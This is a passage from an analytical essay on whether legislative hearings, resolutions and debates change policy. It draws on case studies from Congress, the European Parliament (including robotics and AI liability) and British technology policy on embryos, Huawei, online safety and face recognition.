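The early rise in error rates probably does not mean that hearings make agencies more careless. Agencies estimate these rates by checking a sample of the previous year's payments, and an agency that has just faced a difficult hearing is likely to check more closely. The health department also told a House committee in 2016 that stricter requirements can raise errors for a while and that the benefits may take years to appear.

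Ban and Hill consider the improvement small. The federal highway construction programme made about $697 million in improper payments in 2021, out of $49 billion. By their programme-level estimate, a hearing would cut that by about $99 million, to nearly $600 million. Across government, the average improper payment rate rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021, despite the hearings. They conclude that Congress's ability to control the modern bureaucracy is in doubt.

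Ban and Hill's pessimism depends a good deal on the yearly figures. A lasting drop of 1.5 points would be about a quarter of the 2021 average, which few people would call small, but at 0.17 points a year it would take nearly nine years. The steady-change equation also handles repeat hearings oddly. It predicts a rate half a point lower five years after an agency's hearing than in the year it testified, but if a committee calls the agency back, the count of years returns to zero and the predicted gain disappears. Ban and Hill's finding does hold when they account for how many hearings an agency has had.

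The last row of the table casts doubt on the claim that hearings work. Suppose the Labor Department testified in 2005 and has improved slowly ever since, and the Agriculture Department testified in 2010. A standard analysis compares Agriculture partly with Labor, whose continuing improvement makes the effect of Agriculture's hearing look smaller than it was. In other cases, such comparisons make the effect look larger. After Ban and Hill removed them, too little information remained to distinguish a modest improvement from none.

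However, their study is stronger than Feinstein's on selection. They found that recent changes in an agency's improper payments did not predict whether Congress would call it to a hearing, so committees were less likely to have been picking agencies that were already improving.

### Why both can be right

Over a few years, the two estimates are roughly the same size, but only if the improvement lasts. An improvement of 0.17 points a year adds up to 0.85 points over five years, about 14% of the 2021 average rate, and Feinstein's 18.5% is also a proportion. Ban and Hill suspect that some agencies lose interest after a while, but they cannot tell from their data whether this happens.

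The problems also differ in who can fix them. Somebody senior can resolve many of Feinstein's infractions by ordering staff to write the overdue rule, discipline the official or build the database. But reducing improper payments depends on thousands of clinics, claimants and contractors filling in forms correctly. The health department's successes seem to have come largely from teaching suppliers how to document their claims. An agency head can promise a committee to do that, but the results depend on people outside the agency.

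The history of improper payments also bears on the conditional view, because in this case binding steps did follow. Congress passed laws, and in 2009 President Obama issued an executive order that made each agency name an official responsible for the problem. The improper payment rate fell by at most 1.25 percentage points between 2009 and 2013, and later laws produced no similar fall. Instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills had no clear effect either. Laws and orders apply to every agency at once, which makes their effects harder to isolate. Still, if binding measures did no better than hearings, the hearings were probably not weak because they lacked binding force.

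Evidence on party control gives little support to the conditional view. If hearings worked through threats, they should do more when the same party controls Congress and the presidency. Ban and Hill estimate that the improvement is twice as large in such periods, but their estimates are so uncertain that the difference could easily be due to chance. Feinstein found no discernible difference.

A committee's chief oversight counsel told Ban and Hill in an interview that "when we yell at the [agency], it actually does matter", because officials need to know that somebody is watching. A staff director on another committee thought that hearings get senior executives to take charge of an issue. If they are right, hearings work largely by setting an agency's agenda. But committee staff organise hearings for a living, so they are not neutral on this question.

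### Agencies whose goals nobody agrees on

Ban and Hill relied on agreement in Congress, where nobody defends improper payments. Members rarely agree like this about technology regulation. Some think the Federal Trade Commission is too hard on large platforms and others think it is too soft, and an official may hear both complaints in one morning. Since the official cannot satisfy both sides, the safest course may be to change nothing.

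Feinstein reran his analysis on the 2,070 infractions most open to political dispute, including those involving rulemaking and the treatment of regulated industries. The estimated reduction was 14.6%, but the margin of error runs from a reduction of about 31% to a slight increase. Hearings on contested subjects may therefore work nearly as well as others, or not at all. Ban and Hill raise the possibility that hearings have the most effect when a party uses them to embarrass the other party's president, but they leave it to future research.

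The effect of a hearing is also hard to measure, because a regulator that responds to criticism may record more problems at first. Suppose a committee criticises a regulator over fires in home batteries, and the regulator then opens a hotline that fire services use. Recorded fires rise from 40 in the year before the hearing to 70, and a journalist would probably report that the problem had got worse. Improper payments followed the same course, rising when agencies began to look properly and falling two to four years later. For a technology, the fall may never appear in the figures, because by then people are buying a different product.

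Members can more easily tell whether a hearing worked if they ask for something they can check, such as a published rule or a team in place by a certain date. The tyre safety hearing got its database that way. But an agency may deliver a database without making tyres safer. Ban and Hill found no clear gain from holding longer hearings or calling more of an agency's officials.

### Asking the Commission for a law

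The European Parliament's resolutions mostly concern laws that do not exist yet, so researchers have counted what the Commission does with the Parliament's requests. In the 2009–14 parliament, members adopted 572 ordinary own-initiative reports and 19 of the stronger requests under Article 225, according to Ridley's *The European Parliament as legislator* (2021).

Ridley reports findings by Parliament's own researchers on the legislative requests that members made between January 2017 and May 2019. The Commission replied to 66% of the requests and met its three-month deadline for 11%. It carried out the action it had promised in 56% of cases. If the 56% is a share of the requests that got a reply, the Commission delivered on at most 37% of all requests, and the promised action may have been something less than a law. For 2009–14, the Commission fully carried out about a third of requests.

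These figures have the same defect as the British counts of accepted recommendations, since the Commission may already have planned some of the 37. The timing of the counts also matters. The European Parliamentary Research Service has since published a third edition of the research, covering 2022 to 2024, which sorts the Commission's answers into specific, general and mixed ones. The service's *Scrutiny Toolbox* explains that this edition covers ordinary resolutions adopted up to May 2024 but follows the Commission's actions only until 31 July of that year. The Commission therefore had only a few weeks to act on requests from that spring, although laws take years to make.

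The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Examples of Parliament's impact* (2024) collects cases in which Parliament made a difference. The collection is useful for finding cases to investigate, but it cannot give a success rate because it lists only successes.

Political scientists have looked for the influence of Parliament's own-initiative reports in what the Commission and lawmakers wrote afterwards. One dataset contains every substantive reference to such a report in the Commission's preparatory papers and legislative proposals from 2000 to 2017. Reports on salient subjects, and reports connected to the work of the other EU institutions, were the most likely to be mentioned. Ideology explained less about which reports were mentioned. For another dataset, they used software to match the wording of resolutions from 2000 onwards to the laws that followed, usually two or more years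 later, and made sure that Parliament had called for action before the Commission announced its plans.

A Commission proposal that cites a Parliament report is better evidence of influence than one that merely resembles it, because an official at least knew about the report. It is still weak evidence, since citing Parliament is easy and may please the members who will vote on the proposal. Resolutions also succeed more often on salient subjects where other institutions are already working, but this could be a selection effect, because the Commission was likely to act on those subjects anyway. Checking dates prevents crediting a resolution with a decision the Commission had already announced, but it doesn't rule out the selection effect, because pressure on the Commission can build for years before it announces anything.

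Maurer and Wolf (2020), in a study for Parliament, argue that own-initiative reports are a widely underestimated way of shaping the EU's agenda, and that Parliament can persuade the Commission by creating a cooperative climate. An amendment to a draft resolution, which the website Parltrack reproduces, cites the same study but says it is "deeply regrettable" that only a third of Parliament's initiatives succeed and that most Article 225 requests since 2011 have had no positive reply. Both views are defensible, since a third is a low success rate for instructions but a good one for suggestions from a body that cannot make the Commission act on them.

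The Commission has one strong reason to listen to Parliament. It can propose a law, but on most subjects only Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, can pass it. Ridley cites research in which the Commission's announced priorities accounted for only around 40% of the laws the EU adopted. The Commission can learn from a resolution what Parliament would vote for. If this is why resolutions work, they should have more effect where Parliament must agree to a law than where it is merely consulted. Researchers could test this by comparing the two.

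Parliament's resolutions should also carry more weight when a majority of all members backs them, as Article 225 requires for formal requests for legislation. Ridley found no clear evidence that the Commission gives these requests more weight than ordinary ones. But Parliament has made few of them, and it may save the procedure for demands the Commission has already resisted.

### Robots as electronic persons

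On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament used Article 225 to ask the Commission for civil law rules on robotics. The resolution, which the Luxembourg socialist Mady Delvaux drafted, passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. It dealt mainly with liability when a machine that makes its own decisions hurts somebody. Members asked for a law on this and suggested that the Commission look at compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. They also wanted a register of advanced robots, a code of ethics for engineers, a "black box" to record what a robot did and why, and perhaps a European agency for robotics and AI.

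Most of the attention went to a clause in which members asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" who would be responsible for the damage they caused. Companies are already legal persons, so the idea is less strange than it sounds. Critics objected that it might let manufacturers escape responsibility. In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against it.

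The Commission did not propose a robotics law within the year it has to answer such a request with a bill. It published an AI strategy in April 2018, and its expert group on liability concluded in November 2019 that machines did not need to be legal persons. When Parliament passed a new Article 225 request on AI liability in October 2020, its members had come to agree that AI systems did not need legal personality.

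The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 and which became law in 2024, resembles the 2017 resolution in several ways. These similarities do not prove that the resolution led to the Act. Providers must register most high-risk AI systems in an EU database, similar to the resolution's proposed register of robots. The systems must keep automatic logs, much like the proposed black box, and a human must be able to stop them. An AI Office inside the Commission does some of what the proposed agency might have done.

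But registers and logs were familiar from other European product rules, and officials could have used them without having read the 2017 resolution. There were other possible causes too. In October 2017 the heads of the EU's governments asked the Commission for an approach to AI, and in 2019 another of the Commission's expert groups published ethics guidelines that included human oversight and record-keeping. When the Commission presented its proposal, it mentioned requests from Parliament and named the resolutions of October 2020, but it had announced that it was considering a law before those resolutions passed. Only the officials who drafted the clauses could say whether any of them came from the 2017 resolution. The Act also regulates the safety of AI systems and does not provide compensation for people they harm, which was the main subject of that resolution.

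That request was handled separately and fared worse. In 2020 Parliament had asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk systems, backed by compulsory insurance, so that victims would not have to prove fault. The AI liability directive that the Commission proposed in September 2022 was milder. It would have given victims easier access to evidence and let courts sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. Even this made little progress, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Axel Voss, the German member in charge of it in Parliament, protested.

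Parliament got part of what it wanted through another law. In 2024 the EU replaced its 1985 product liability directive with a version that covers software, including AI, and applies to products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026. But the Commission already had to report on the old directive every five years, and an update in the 2020s could hardly have left out software. Parliament's pressure may have affected the details or speed of the reform, but is unlikely to have been the reason for it.

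The case gives some support to the view that debate softens up proposals over time. Members raised the idea of electronic persons, experts criticized it heavily, and by 2020 Parliament had rejected it and kept the more practical demand. But the Commission had never wanted electronic persons, so policy on that point ended up where it would have been without the debate. The resolution's clearest effect may have been on Parliament's thinking.

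### A promise before a vote

In July 2019, between the two resolutions, Ursula von der Leyen needed Parliament to approve her as president of the Commission. She promised to put forward legislation on AI within her first 100 days and to answer Article 225 requests with a legislative act. Parliament approved her by 383 votes, nine more than she needed.

This is the best evidence in the Brussels material for the conditional view. For years Parliament had been asking the Commission to take its requests more seriously. It got a promise when von der Leyen needed its votes to become Commission president, and that vote was binding. Her AI promise also gave officials a deadline, which no resolution had done. They missed it, publishing a discussion paper in February 2020 instead of proposing a law, but they proposed one fourteen months later. Von der Leyen may have been planning to act on AI anyway,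 since governments wanted it too. The promise about Parliament's requests is harder to explain without the vote, because it limited the Commission's own freedom.

According to EIPA's *The European Parliament and the Right of Initiative* (2021), a paper from an institute that trains public officials, Parliament has used its right to request laws more often in response to a commitment by von der Leyen. In June 2022 members voted by 420 to 117 for a resolution regretting that they still had no general right to propose laws themselves (European Parliament, *Parliament's right of initiative*). The Commission, however, has interpreted von der Leyen's commitment loosely. In 2025 it answered a resolution touching on the freedom of scientific research by pointing to a study, begun the previous October, as a basis for "possible future legislative action", and described its approach as fully consistent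 with the commitment (European Commission, 2025).

The sceptics are right about most individual resolutions, but asking sometimes matters. In Washington, Feinstein's comparison suggests that hearings do have some effect on agencies, although Ban and Hill's most cautious estimate is consistent with no effect on one stubborn problem. Neither study can show whether agencies respond to publicity or to the threat of legislation, because both were always present. The Brussels record separates the possible reasons slightly better. Parliament made its requests under the same rules before and after July 2019, but the Commission became more willing to promise laws when its future president needed to win a vote in Parliament.

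Maurer and Wolf have suggested making such pressure permanent. Under a reform that Ridley describes, an Article 225 request would become a draft law if the Commission failed to act on it, and Parliament and the Council would then negotiate over Parliament's text. Ridley expects that the Commission would respond much faster to keep its near-monopoly on proposing laws. Parliament would have to write full bills instead of general requests. The reform would also require a treaty change, which every member state would have to ratify.

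## British technology policy: embryos, 5G, online safety and face recognition

Counting accepted recommendations cannot explain why a minister accepted any of them, but process tracing sometimes can. This section examines four cases. Ministers gave up a planned ban on hybrid embryos six weeks after a committee attacked it. They banned the Chinese company Huawei from 5G mobile networks four months after nearly losing a vote on the issue. They passed an online safety law that resembled a committee's request, but they had promised a law before the committee reported. They let police use of live face recognition spread for more than six years after a committee asked them to halt it. The cases were chosen for contrast, so they cannot show how often debates succeed, but they allow a close look at the other pressures on ministers.

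### Hybrid embryos

Scientists can take stem cells for research from embryos a few days old, but human eggs are scarce because fertility patients need them. In November 2006 two teams, at King's College London and Newcastle University, applied for licences to use animal eggs instead. They planned to replace an egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all its genes, with the nucleus of a human cell. Biologists call the result a cytoplasmic hybrid. A "true" hybrid comes from human sperm and an animal egg, or from animal sperm and a human egg.

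On 14 December 2006 the Department of Health published a white paper, a statement of plans for a new law. It proposed to prohibit both kinds of hybrid, citing public unease, and to keep a power to allow exceptions later. The Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry on 10 January 2007 and reported on 5 April. Its *Select Committee on Science and Technology Fifth Report* argued that it made no sense to delay useful research, and that the regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, should be able to license it straight away, provided that nobody implanted such an embryo in a woman or kept one beyond 14 days without a proven need.

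Six weeks later the government published a draft bill that contradicted itself. Clause 17 of the Department of Health's *Human Tissue and Embryos (Draft) Bill* (2007) still prohibits hybrids, but in the introduction the government says it now intends to allow research on every kind except true hybrids. Ministers most likely changed the policy too late for their lawyers to redraft the clause. A printer's mark on the cover is dated 30 April, so they probably made the decision in the few weeks after the committee reported.

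The department said it changed its mind because of the scientific evidence from the inquiry and because the recommendations were the consensus view of a parliamentary committee. Government departments do not often credit a committee this directly. But this department was about to send a contentious bill to Parliament, which gave it a reason to be gracious to MPs, so the other explanations need checking.

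Scientists were lobbying hard in the same weeks. Pincock, in *Groups unite to oppose UK hybrid ban*, reported that on the day of the committee's report more than two hundred medical charities and patient groups publicly opposed the ban. Castle (2007), covering the reversal for Reuters, wrote that the government had given in to fierce protest from researchers. According to Understanding Animal Research's *Hype, hope and hybrids*, many people had worked to get scientists, doctors and patients heard.

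The government was also divided. The trade department, which funded much of British science, and the regulator had both told the committee that they favoured allowing the research. The Times had quoted Tony Blair, then prime minister, as saying that the government was "not dead set" against the experiments.

The lobbying is hard to separate from the inquiry because the scientists did much of their lobbying through it. Stephen Minger of King's and Lyle Armstrong of Newcastle both gave evidence. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *Speaking up for embryo and animal research* credits the academy's own 2007 report as instrumental in the government's decision. But the academy published that report in June, after ministers had announced their new position on 17 May. The report could not have prompted the change, though it may have helped ministers keep to their new position.

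There is better evidence that the committee influenced the bill's wording. The white paper had used "hybrid" and "chimera" (an embryo with cells from two sources) so loosely that witnesses disagreed about what it would ban. Minger feared that the ban could affect the 20,000 or so strains of laboratory mice and rats that carry human disease genes. The minister, Caroline Flint, listed the types she meant only after the committee pressed her. The draft bill's introduction separately defines three of them. The bill also leaves out embryos that the Home Office already regulated under animal research law, as the committee had asked.

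The size of the reversal is debatable. Flint insisted that the white paper had been a "liberalisation" because it left open the possibility of allowing hybrid embryos. The committee found this astounding, since none of its witnesses had read the white paper that way. Biotechnology companies thought that little had changed, according to PharmaTimes' *Stem cell supporters underwhelmed by hybrid embryo concessions* (2007), and clause 17 gave some support to that view.

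Without the first committee's inquiry, the department would probably have published the ban in May. Scientists would then have made the same case to the joint committee of both Houses that examined the draft bill over the summer and, according to the Department of Health, heard 46 witnesses. The government replied on 8 October with a revised plan. If so, the inquiry brought forward by perhaps five months a concession that was likely anyway, and made the law clearer than it would have been.

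Later events support the same conclusion. The regulator licensed both teams in January 2008 under the old law, so the research could go ahead unless Parliament stopped it. In May 2008 the Commons rejected a ban on hybrid embryos by 336 votes to 176. MPs gave final approval to the bill in October by 355 to 129, according to the Associated Press's *Britain Approves Use of Hybrid Human-Animal Embryos for Stem Cell Research* (2008). The Act also allowed the regulator to license true hybrids, which ministers had refused to permit in May 2007.

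A sceptic could still argue that ministers were only judging whether the bill would pass. It had to get through both Houses on a subject where party discipline is weak, so when the department referred to consensus, it may have meant the likely votes as much as the strength of the evidence.

### Huawei and the 5G networks

In January 2020 the government decided that Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, could supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of Britain's 5G networks. Officials classed the company as a "high-risk vendor" because of its links to the Chinese state. The United States and Australia had already excluded it, and many Conservative MPs wanted Britain to do the same.

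Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, opened a debate in Westminster Hall on 4 March. Former Conservative ministers supported him, as did Labour, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party MPs (Parallel Parliament, 2020). Labour's spokesperson announced that her party would table amendments on high-risk vendors to a bill then going through the Commons. The minister, Matt Warman, therefore faced criticism from his own party and possible votes on Labour's amendments.

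Warman said the government wanted to reach a position where "we do not have to use a high-risk vendor". Duncan Smith asked whether the policy was now zero high-risk vendors. Warman answered that the aim was not to be reliant on such companies, and that he could not give a timetable. But in his last sentence he said "we will work to move towards no involvement of high-risk vendors." This went further, because a country that does not have to use Huawei may still choose to. He talked until the time ran out and the motion lapsed, so the Commons did not even resolve that it had considered the subject.

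Six days later Duncan Smith moved an amendment that would have stopped operators from using high-risk vendors after 31 December 2022. He attached it to a bill about installing broadband in blocks of flats, which he admitted was not the right bill, but he said his view was "any port in a storm". Another rebel complained that he had been asking for a debate in government time since the previous summer. According to Hansard (2020), three Conservative backbenchers read Warman's last sentence back to ministers, and one asked whether it was "still a live statement". The government's briefing that afternoon had returned to the weaker wording.

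Despite its majority of 80, the government won by only 306 votes to 282, The Register (2020) reported. Scoffin, in *Huawei rebel MPs nearly defeat government over bill promising faster broadband*, counted 38 Conservatives who voted for the amendment. If another 13 had changed sides, the government would have lost. During the debate, ministers had promised a telecoms security bill before the summer recess. This won over some critics but also guaranteed them a more suitable bill to amend within months. The New Statesman called the result a pyrrhic victory for Downing Street.

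On 14 July Oliver Dowden, the culture secretary, told the Commons that operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and would have to remove all of it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The timing doesn't show that the rebellion succeeded, because US policy had also changed in between. On 15 May the US government barred Huawei from using American technology to have its chips designed and made. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that had judged the risk manageable in January, reviewed its advice and concluded that it could no longer vouch for Huawei's products, which would have to be redesigned around unfamiliar parts.

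The rebels had shown their strength by March, but the government kept the 35% limit for two more months. It dropped the limit within nine weeks of the sanctions, which Dowden gave as the reason for the new technical advice. A researcher who looked only at timing and the official explanation would attribute little of the change to MPs.

The sanctions affected equipment that Huawei had yet to make, which explains why ministers stopped new purchases, but they gave much less reason to remove equipment that operators had already installed. Dowden told MPs that he knew they had sought a commitment to remove Huawei altogether, and he offered the 2027 date in response. His remark suggests that pressure from MPs contributed to the removal requirement, though it isn't conclusive, because ministers like to please their backbenchers.

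The financial case against a ban also weakened. In Westminster Hall, Labour's spokesperson had cited an industry estimate that the delay from barring Huawei would cost £7 billion, and Warman had said the 35% limit would cost BT alone £500 million. A minister might well refuse a concession that expensive even with 38 rebels in his own party. Once the sanctions had made Huawei a less reliable supplier, the government had less to gain by refusing. Dowden's version, which he said would cost up to £2 billion, was also cheaper than the rebels' because it gave companies five more years.

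If the sanctions had come without a rebellion, the government would probably still have stopped new purchases, but it might not have set a date for removal. If there had been a rebellion but no sanctions, the security bill would have brought another close vote, and ministers might have offered a lower limit or a distant end date. Cabinet papers may eventually show whether anyone used the new technical advice as a convenient way to avoid a fight with the party, and how much the hardening of attitudes to China during the pandemic mattered.

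The Westminster Hall debate deserves less credit than the vote. It produced one sentence that ministers had to defend, though that sentence committed them to little, and it let the two groups of critics see each other a week before they voted together. The promised bill also came late. MPs gave it a second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, on 30 November, according to Julian Lewis' *Telecommunications (Security) Bill* (2020). The government had promised the bill by the recess, and it had already announced the main decision eight days before that recess.

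### Online safety

In February 2019 the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee published the final report of its inquiry into disinformation and "fake news". The committee recommended a compulsory code of ethics for technology companies, an independent regulator that could fine them, and a levy to pay for regulation. Seven weeks later the government's *Online Harms White Paper* proposed codes of practice, an independent regulator that could issue fines, and funding from the industry. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023.

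The resemblance is close, but the government was planning to legislate before the committee reported. The Conservative manifesto of May 2017 had already promised new rules for internet companies and a power to impose a levy on them. Ministers consulted on an internet safety strategy that October. In May 2018, two months before the committee's interim report, they announced that they would publish a white paper and bring in a law. The final report cannot have been the source of the plan, because the seven weeks between it and the white paper were too short to design a regulator and get several departments to agree on it.

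The inquiry began in 2017, however, and committees can change policy before they report. In March 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, told members how the firm had used the data of millions of Facebook users. Ministers promised a law two months later. The hearing may have strengthened their resolve, but newspapers had broken the story ten days before it, and the strategy that led to the law was mainly about protecting children, which was not the committee's subject.

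The committee's influence looks even smaller when its report on fake news is compared with the white paper. The white paper's central proposal was a "duty of care", a legal obligation on companies to protect their users from harm. Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, had developed that idea in 2018 for the Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation. In January 2019 the father of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had taken her own life after seeing many posts about self-harm, spoke publicly about Instagram's part in her death. The health secretary then told social media companies that the government would legislate if they did not act. Each of these is more likely to have shaped the white paper than the committee's report is.

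Little of the Act deals with the committee's own subject. It makes it an offence to send a message the sender knows is false, intending to cause real harm, and it requires Ofcom, the communications regulator, to set up an advisory committee on disinformation. Neither measure would do much about a foreign campaign to influence a referendum. The committee had also asked for an independent investigation into foreign interference in past British votes, and the government refused. Ministers legislated on the part of the committee's request that matched their plans and left out most of the rest.

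There is a stronger case that the inquiry influenced the Act through Damian Collins, who chaired the committee. He went on to chair the joint committee that examined the draft bill in 2021, and he was the minister in charge of the bill from July to October 2022. The joint committee recommended bringing fraudulent advertisements into the bill and requiring pornography sites to check users' ages, and the government did both. Collins's years of questioning technology companies presumably made him better at all three jobs. It is unclear how much of the Act would be different without him, since other MPs and many campaigners wanted the same changes.

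Ministers made a more visible concession when they faced a vote. In January 2023 nearly 50 Conservative MPs backed an amendment to make senior managers criminally liable for failing to protect children. With Labour's support they could have won. The government had previously resisted the idea, but the culture secretary agreed to write such a provision into the bill, and the rebels withdrew. The threat of defeat is by far the best explanation, because the dates, the number of rebels and the content of the concession all fit it, and no comparable outside event intervened.

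### Police use of face recognition

Live face recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a list of people the police want to find. The Metropolitan Police first tried it in August 2016. In July 2019 the Science and Technology Committee, which had reported on embryos twelve years earlier, called for a moratorium on further trials until Parliament had passed a law on the subject and proper oversight was in place.

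The government did not impose a moratorium, and in January 2020 the Metropolitan Police announced that it would move from trials to regular use. If officials had feared the committee much, they would probably have ordered a pause, or at least set new national rules first. The committee was also unlucky with its timing, because Boris Johnson replaced Theresa May as prime minister six days after it reported, and an election followed in December.

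A court did more to change police practice. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used face recognition unlawfully, partly because the force's rules left officers too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, issued national guidance in 2022. Police forces could satisfy the court by tightening their own policies, so the ruling did not oblige ministers to legislate.

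MPs did not debate live facial recognition until 13 November 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs hold first ever debate on live facial recognition*. John Whittingdale, a former Conservative culture secretary, opened the debate in Westminster Hall and called it "somewhat overdue", according to the transcript in Street Guide's *Facial Recognition* (2024). The consensus was that the technology needed its own law, in place of the mixture of general statutes and guidance that police relied on. One Liberal Democrat wanted the police to stop using the technology immediately.

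Diana Johnson, the policing minister, promised to hear concerns from MPs and campaign groups before the end of the year, according to Big Brother Watch's *MPs debate police use of facial recognition for the first time*. The deadline made this firmer than most promises ministers give in Westminster Hall, though she promised only to listen. After the debate, Privacy International wrote to the MPs who had spoken and urged them to follow up with questions to ministers, according to its *PI write to UK MPs following a debate in parliament*. Campaign groups with staff and a single cause can do the checking that busy MPs tend to neglect.

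Whittingdale followed up in 2025 by asking Johnson what the policy was. According to John Whittingdale's *Live Facial Recognition*, she thanked him for the debate and said that she had been listening to the people concerned and would set out her plans. She also said that the Home Office had spent over £3 million on ten vans fitted with the cameras. The vans went to seven more police forces that August.

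On 4 December 2025 the Home Office opened a ten-week consultation on a specific legal framework for face recognition and similar technologies, which is close to what most speakers had asked for 13 months earlier. The minister's dated promise is better evidence of influence than her thanks, since it led to meetings that might not have happened otherwise. A researcher could test this by asking the Home Office whether it had planned those meetings before 13 November 2024, and by checking whether any paper proposing a new law mentions them.

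The government had strong reasons to want a law that had nothing to do with the debate. Labour had come to power in July 2024, and after the riots that August the prime minister, Keir Starmer, called for wider use of face recognition. Because the government wanted every police force to use the technology, it had to worry about losing in court. In August 2025 the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the official equality watchdog, argued that the Metropolitan Police's policy was unlawful, and it intervened in a legal challenge by a man whom the cameras had wrongly identified. A specific law would limit the expansion but also protect it from such challenges, and police forces had their own interest in clear rules.

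The order of events supports this reading. The committee had asked for a law before the cameras were used, but ministers bought the vans and sent them out before asking the public what the law should be. In January 2026, before the consultation closed, the government published a white paper on police reform and promised to increase the number of vans from ten to fifty. The MPs who wanted a halt have not had one, and the debate seems to have affected at most how soon the Home Office dealt with the legal question.

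### Comparing the cases

These cases mostly fit the conditional view. In the embryo case, a bill was on its way, and ministers acted within weeks. On Huawei, they acted after a near defeat and the promise of another bill, although they also needed pressure from Washington. The clearest concession on online safety came when rebels had the votes to win. On face recognition, the committee had no bill to amend, and ministers ignored its main request.

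But other differences between the cases could produce the same pattern. The scientists in 2007 wanted permission to do something, which is easy for a government to grant, while campaigners against face recognition wanted the police to give up a tool that ministers liked. Parts of the government also already agreed with the embryo committee, whereas the face recognition campaigners had no visible ally of this kind inside the Home Office. Four cases are too few to show how much of the difference comes from the threat of a vote and how much from the size of the request.

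The sceptics' view fits the online safety report best, because the government had announced its plan before the committee published anything. The embryo case is the hardest for them to explain, but even there, non-binding debate probably led to an earlier and clearer decision rather than a different one.

| Case | The request | The outcome | Time taken | Main rival cause | Verdict on influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
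| Hybrid embryos | Allow licensed research at once (committee, April 2007) | Ministers gave up the planned ban; the 2008 Act allowed the research | Six weeks to the change of policy; 19 months to the Act | Lobbying by scientists and charities; division within government | Substantial on timing and definitions; the research would probably have gone ahead anyway |
| Huawei in 5G | No high-risk vendors after 2022 (debate and amendment, March 2020) | No new purchases after 2020; removal by the end of 2027 | Four months | American sanctions of May 2020 | Small for the debate; moderate for the vote, mainly on the removal date |
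| Online safety | Regulator, compulsory code and levy; action on disinformation (committee, February 2019) | White paper in April 2019; Online Safety Act in 2023, with little on disinformation | Seven weeks to the white paper; four years and eight months to the Act | Earlier government promises; campaigns for child safety | Little for the report; a clear effect from the threatened amendment of January 2023 |
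| Police face recognition | Moratorium until there was a law (committee, July 2019); a specific law (debate, November 2024) | No moratorium; consultation on a law in December 2025, with more vans | More than six years from the report; 13 months from the debate | Court rulings; the government's wish to expand police use | None visible for the report; possibly a small effect on timing for the debate |

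## American technology hearings: gene splicing, social media and AI

In the British cases, ministers gave way most readily when MPs had a bill to amend. Members of Congress can write their own bills, which should make American hearings a stronger threat, but witnesses know that few bills pass both chambers. Congress has held prominent hearings on gene splicing, social media and AI. On each subject, members proposed strict duties for laboratories or companies, and the most ambitious bills failed or stalled. The checks used on the British cases can still show whether the hearings changed what companies and agencies did.

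### Gene splicing and the law that never came

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. They often grew the result in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and some feared creating a new disease. In 1974 leading scientists called for a pause in the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the agency that paid for most of the research, issued guidelines based on these precautions on 23 June 1976.

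Congress had little to do with the first gene-splicing guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired a health subcommittee, held a half-day hearing in April 1975, two months after the Asilomar conference and six months after the NIH had set up an advisory committee to write the rules. These dates come from a 1981 history by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science.

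The guidelines applied only to NIH-funded research. Three weeks before they came out, some 30 industry representatives met the NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, and hesitated to promise to comply. They worried mainly about their trade secrets.

Other government agencies also funded this research, and here senators probably did make a difference. According to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, the NIH urged its parent department in May 1976 to have the president coordinate the agencies. The health secretary agreed, but the White House did nothing. In July Kennedy and the Republican senator Jacob Javits wrote to President Ford, asking him to extend the guidelines to all research, and on 22 September Kennedy's subcommittee held a joint oversight hearing on them. The president's letters went out that month, and a committee of agencies then met,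 whose members readily agreed to apply the guidelines to their own research. The White House had ignored the same request from inside the government and acted only after the senators wrote, though Fredrickson also mentions alarm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and other cities that were holding their own hearings.

In March 1977 the committee of agencies concluded that existing law could not cover all private laboratories and recommended a new law. Kennedy introduced the administration's bill, one of 12 on the subject in that Congress, on 1 April and then rewrote it. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for members of Congress, lists hearings by four committees in 1977, one of which filled 1,293 printed pages. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) found near consensus that some federal law would come, and Time's *Doomsday* predicted that it would cover industry's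 laboratories. A company deciding that spring whether to follow the guidelines had good reason to expect that they would soon be compulsory.

None of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Kennedy's cleared its committee in July 1977, and a milder House bill cleared two committees the next spring. By then many scientists thought they had exaggerated the danger. Infectious disease specialists who met in June 1977 called the alleged hazards unsubstantiated. That month 137 delegates at a scientific conference signed a letter to Congress against Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Burke Zimmerman, who worked for the House health subcommittee, attributed the bills' failure to scientists' misunderstanding of administrative law and to many amendments on minor procedural points (in *The Recombinant DNA Act*).

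The threat of a law had also led scientists to organise against it. In February 1977 the NIH invited leading scientists to hear passages from the proposed legislation, including the heavy penalties. Fredrickson writes that an acrimonious public forum two weeks later ended any indifference they still had. The biologists both lobbied and made concessions, whereas a company in Glachant's model may lobby instead of making a concession.

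### What the failed bills left behind

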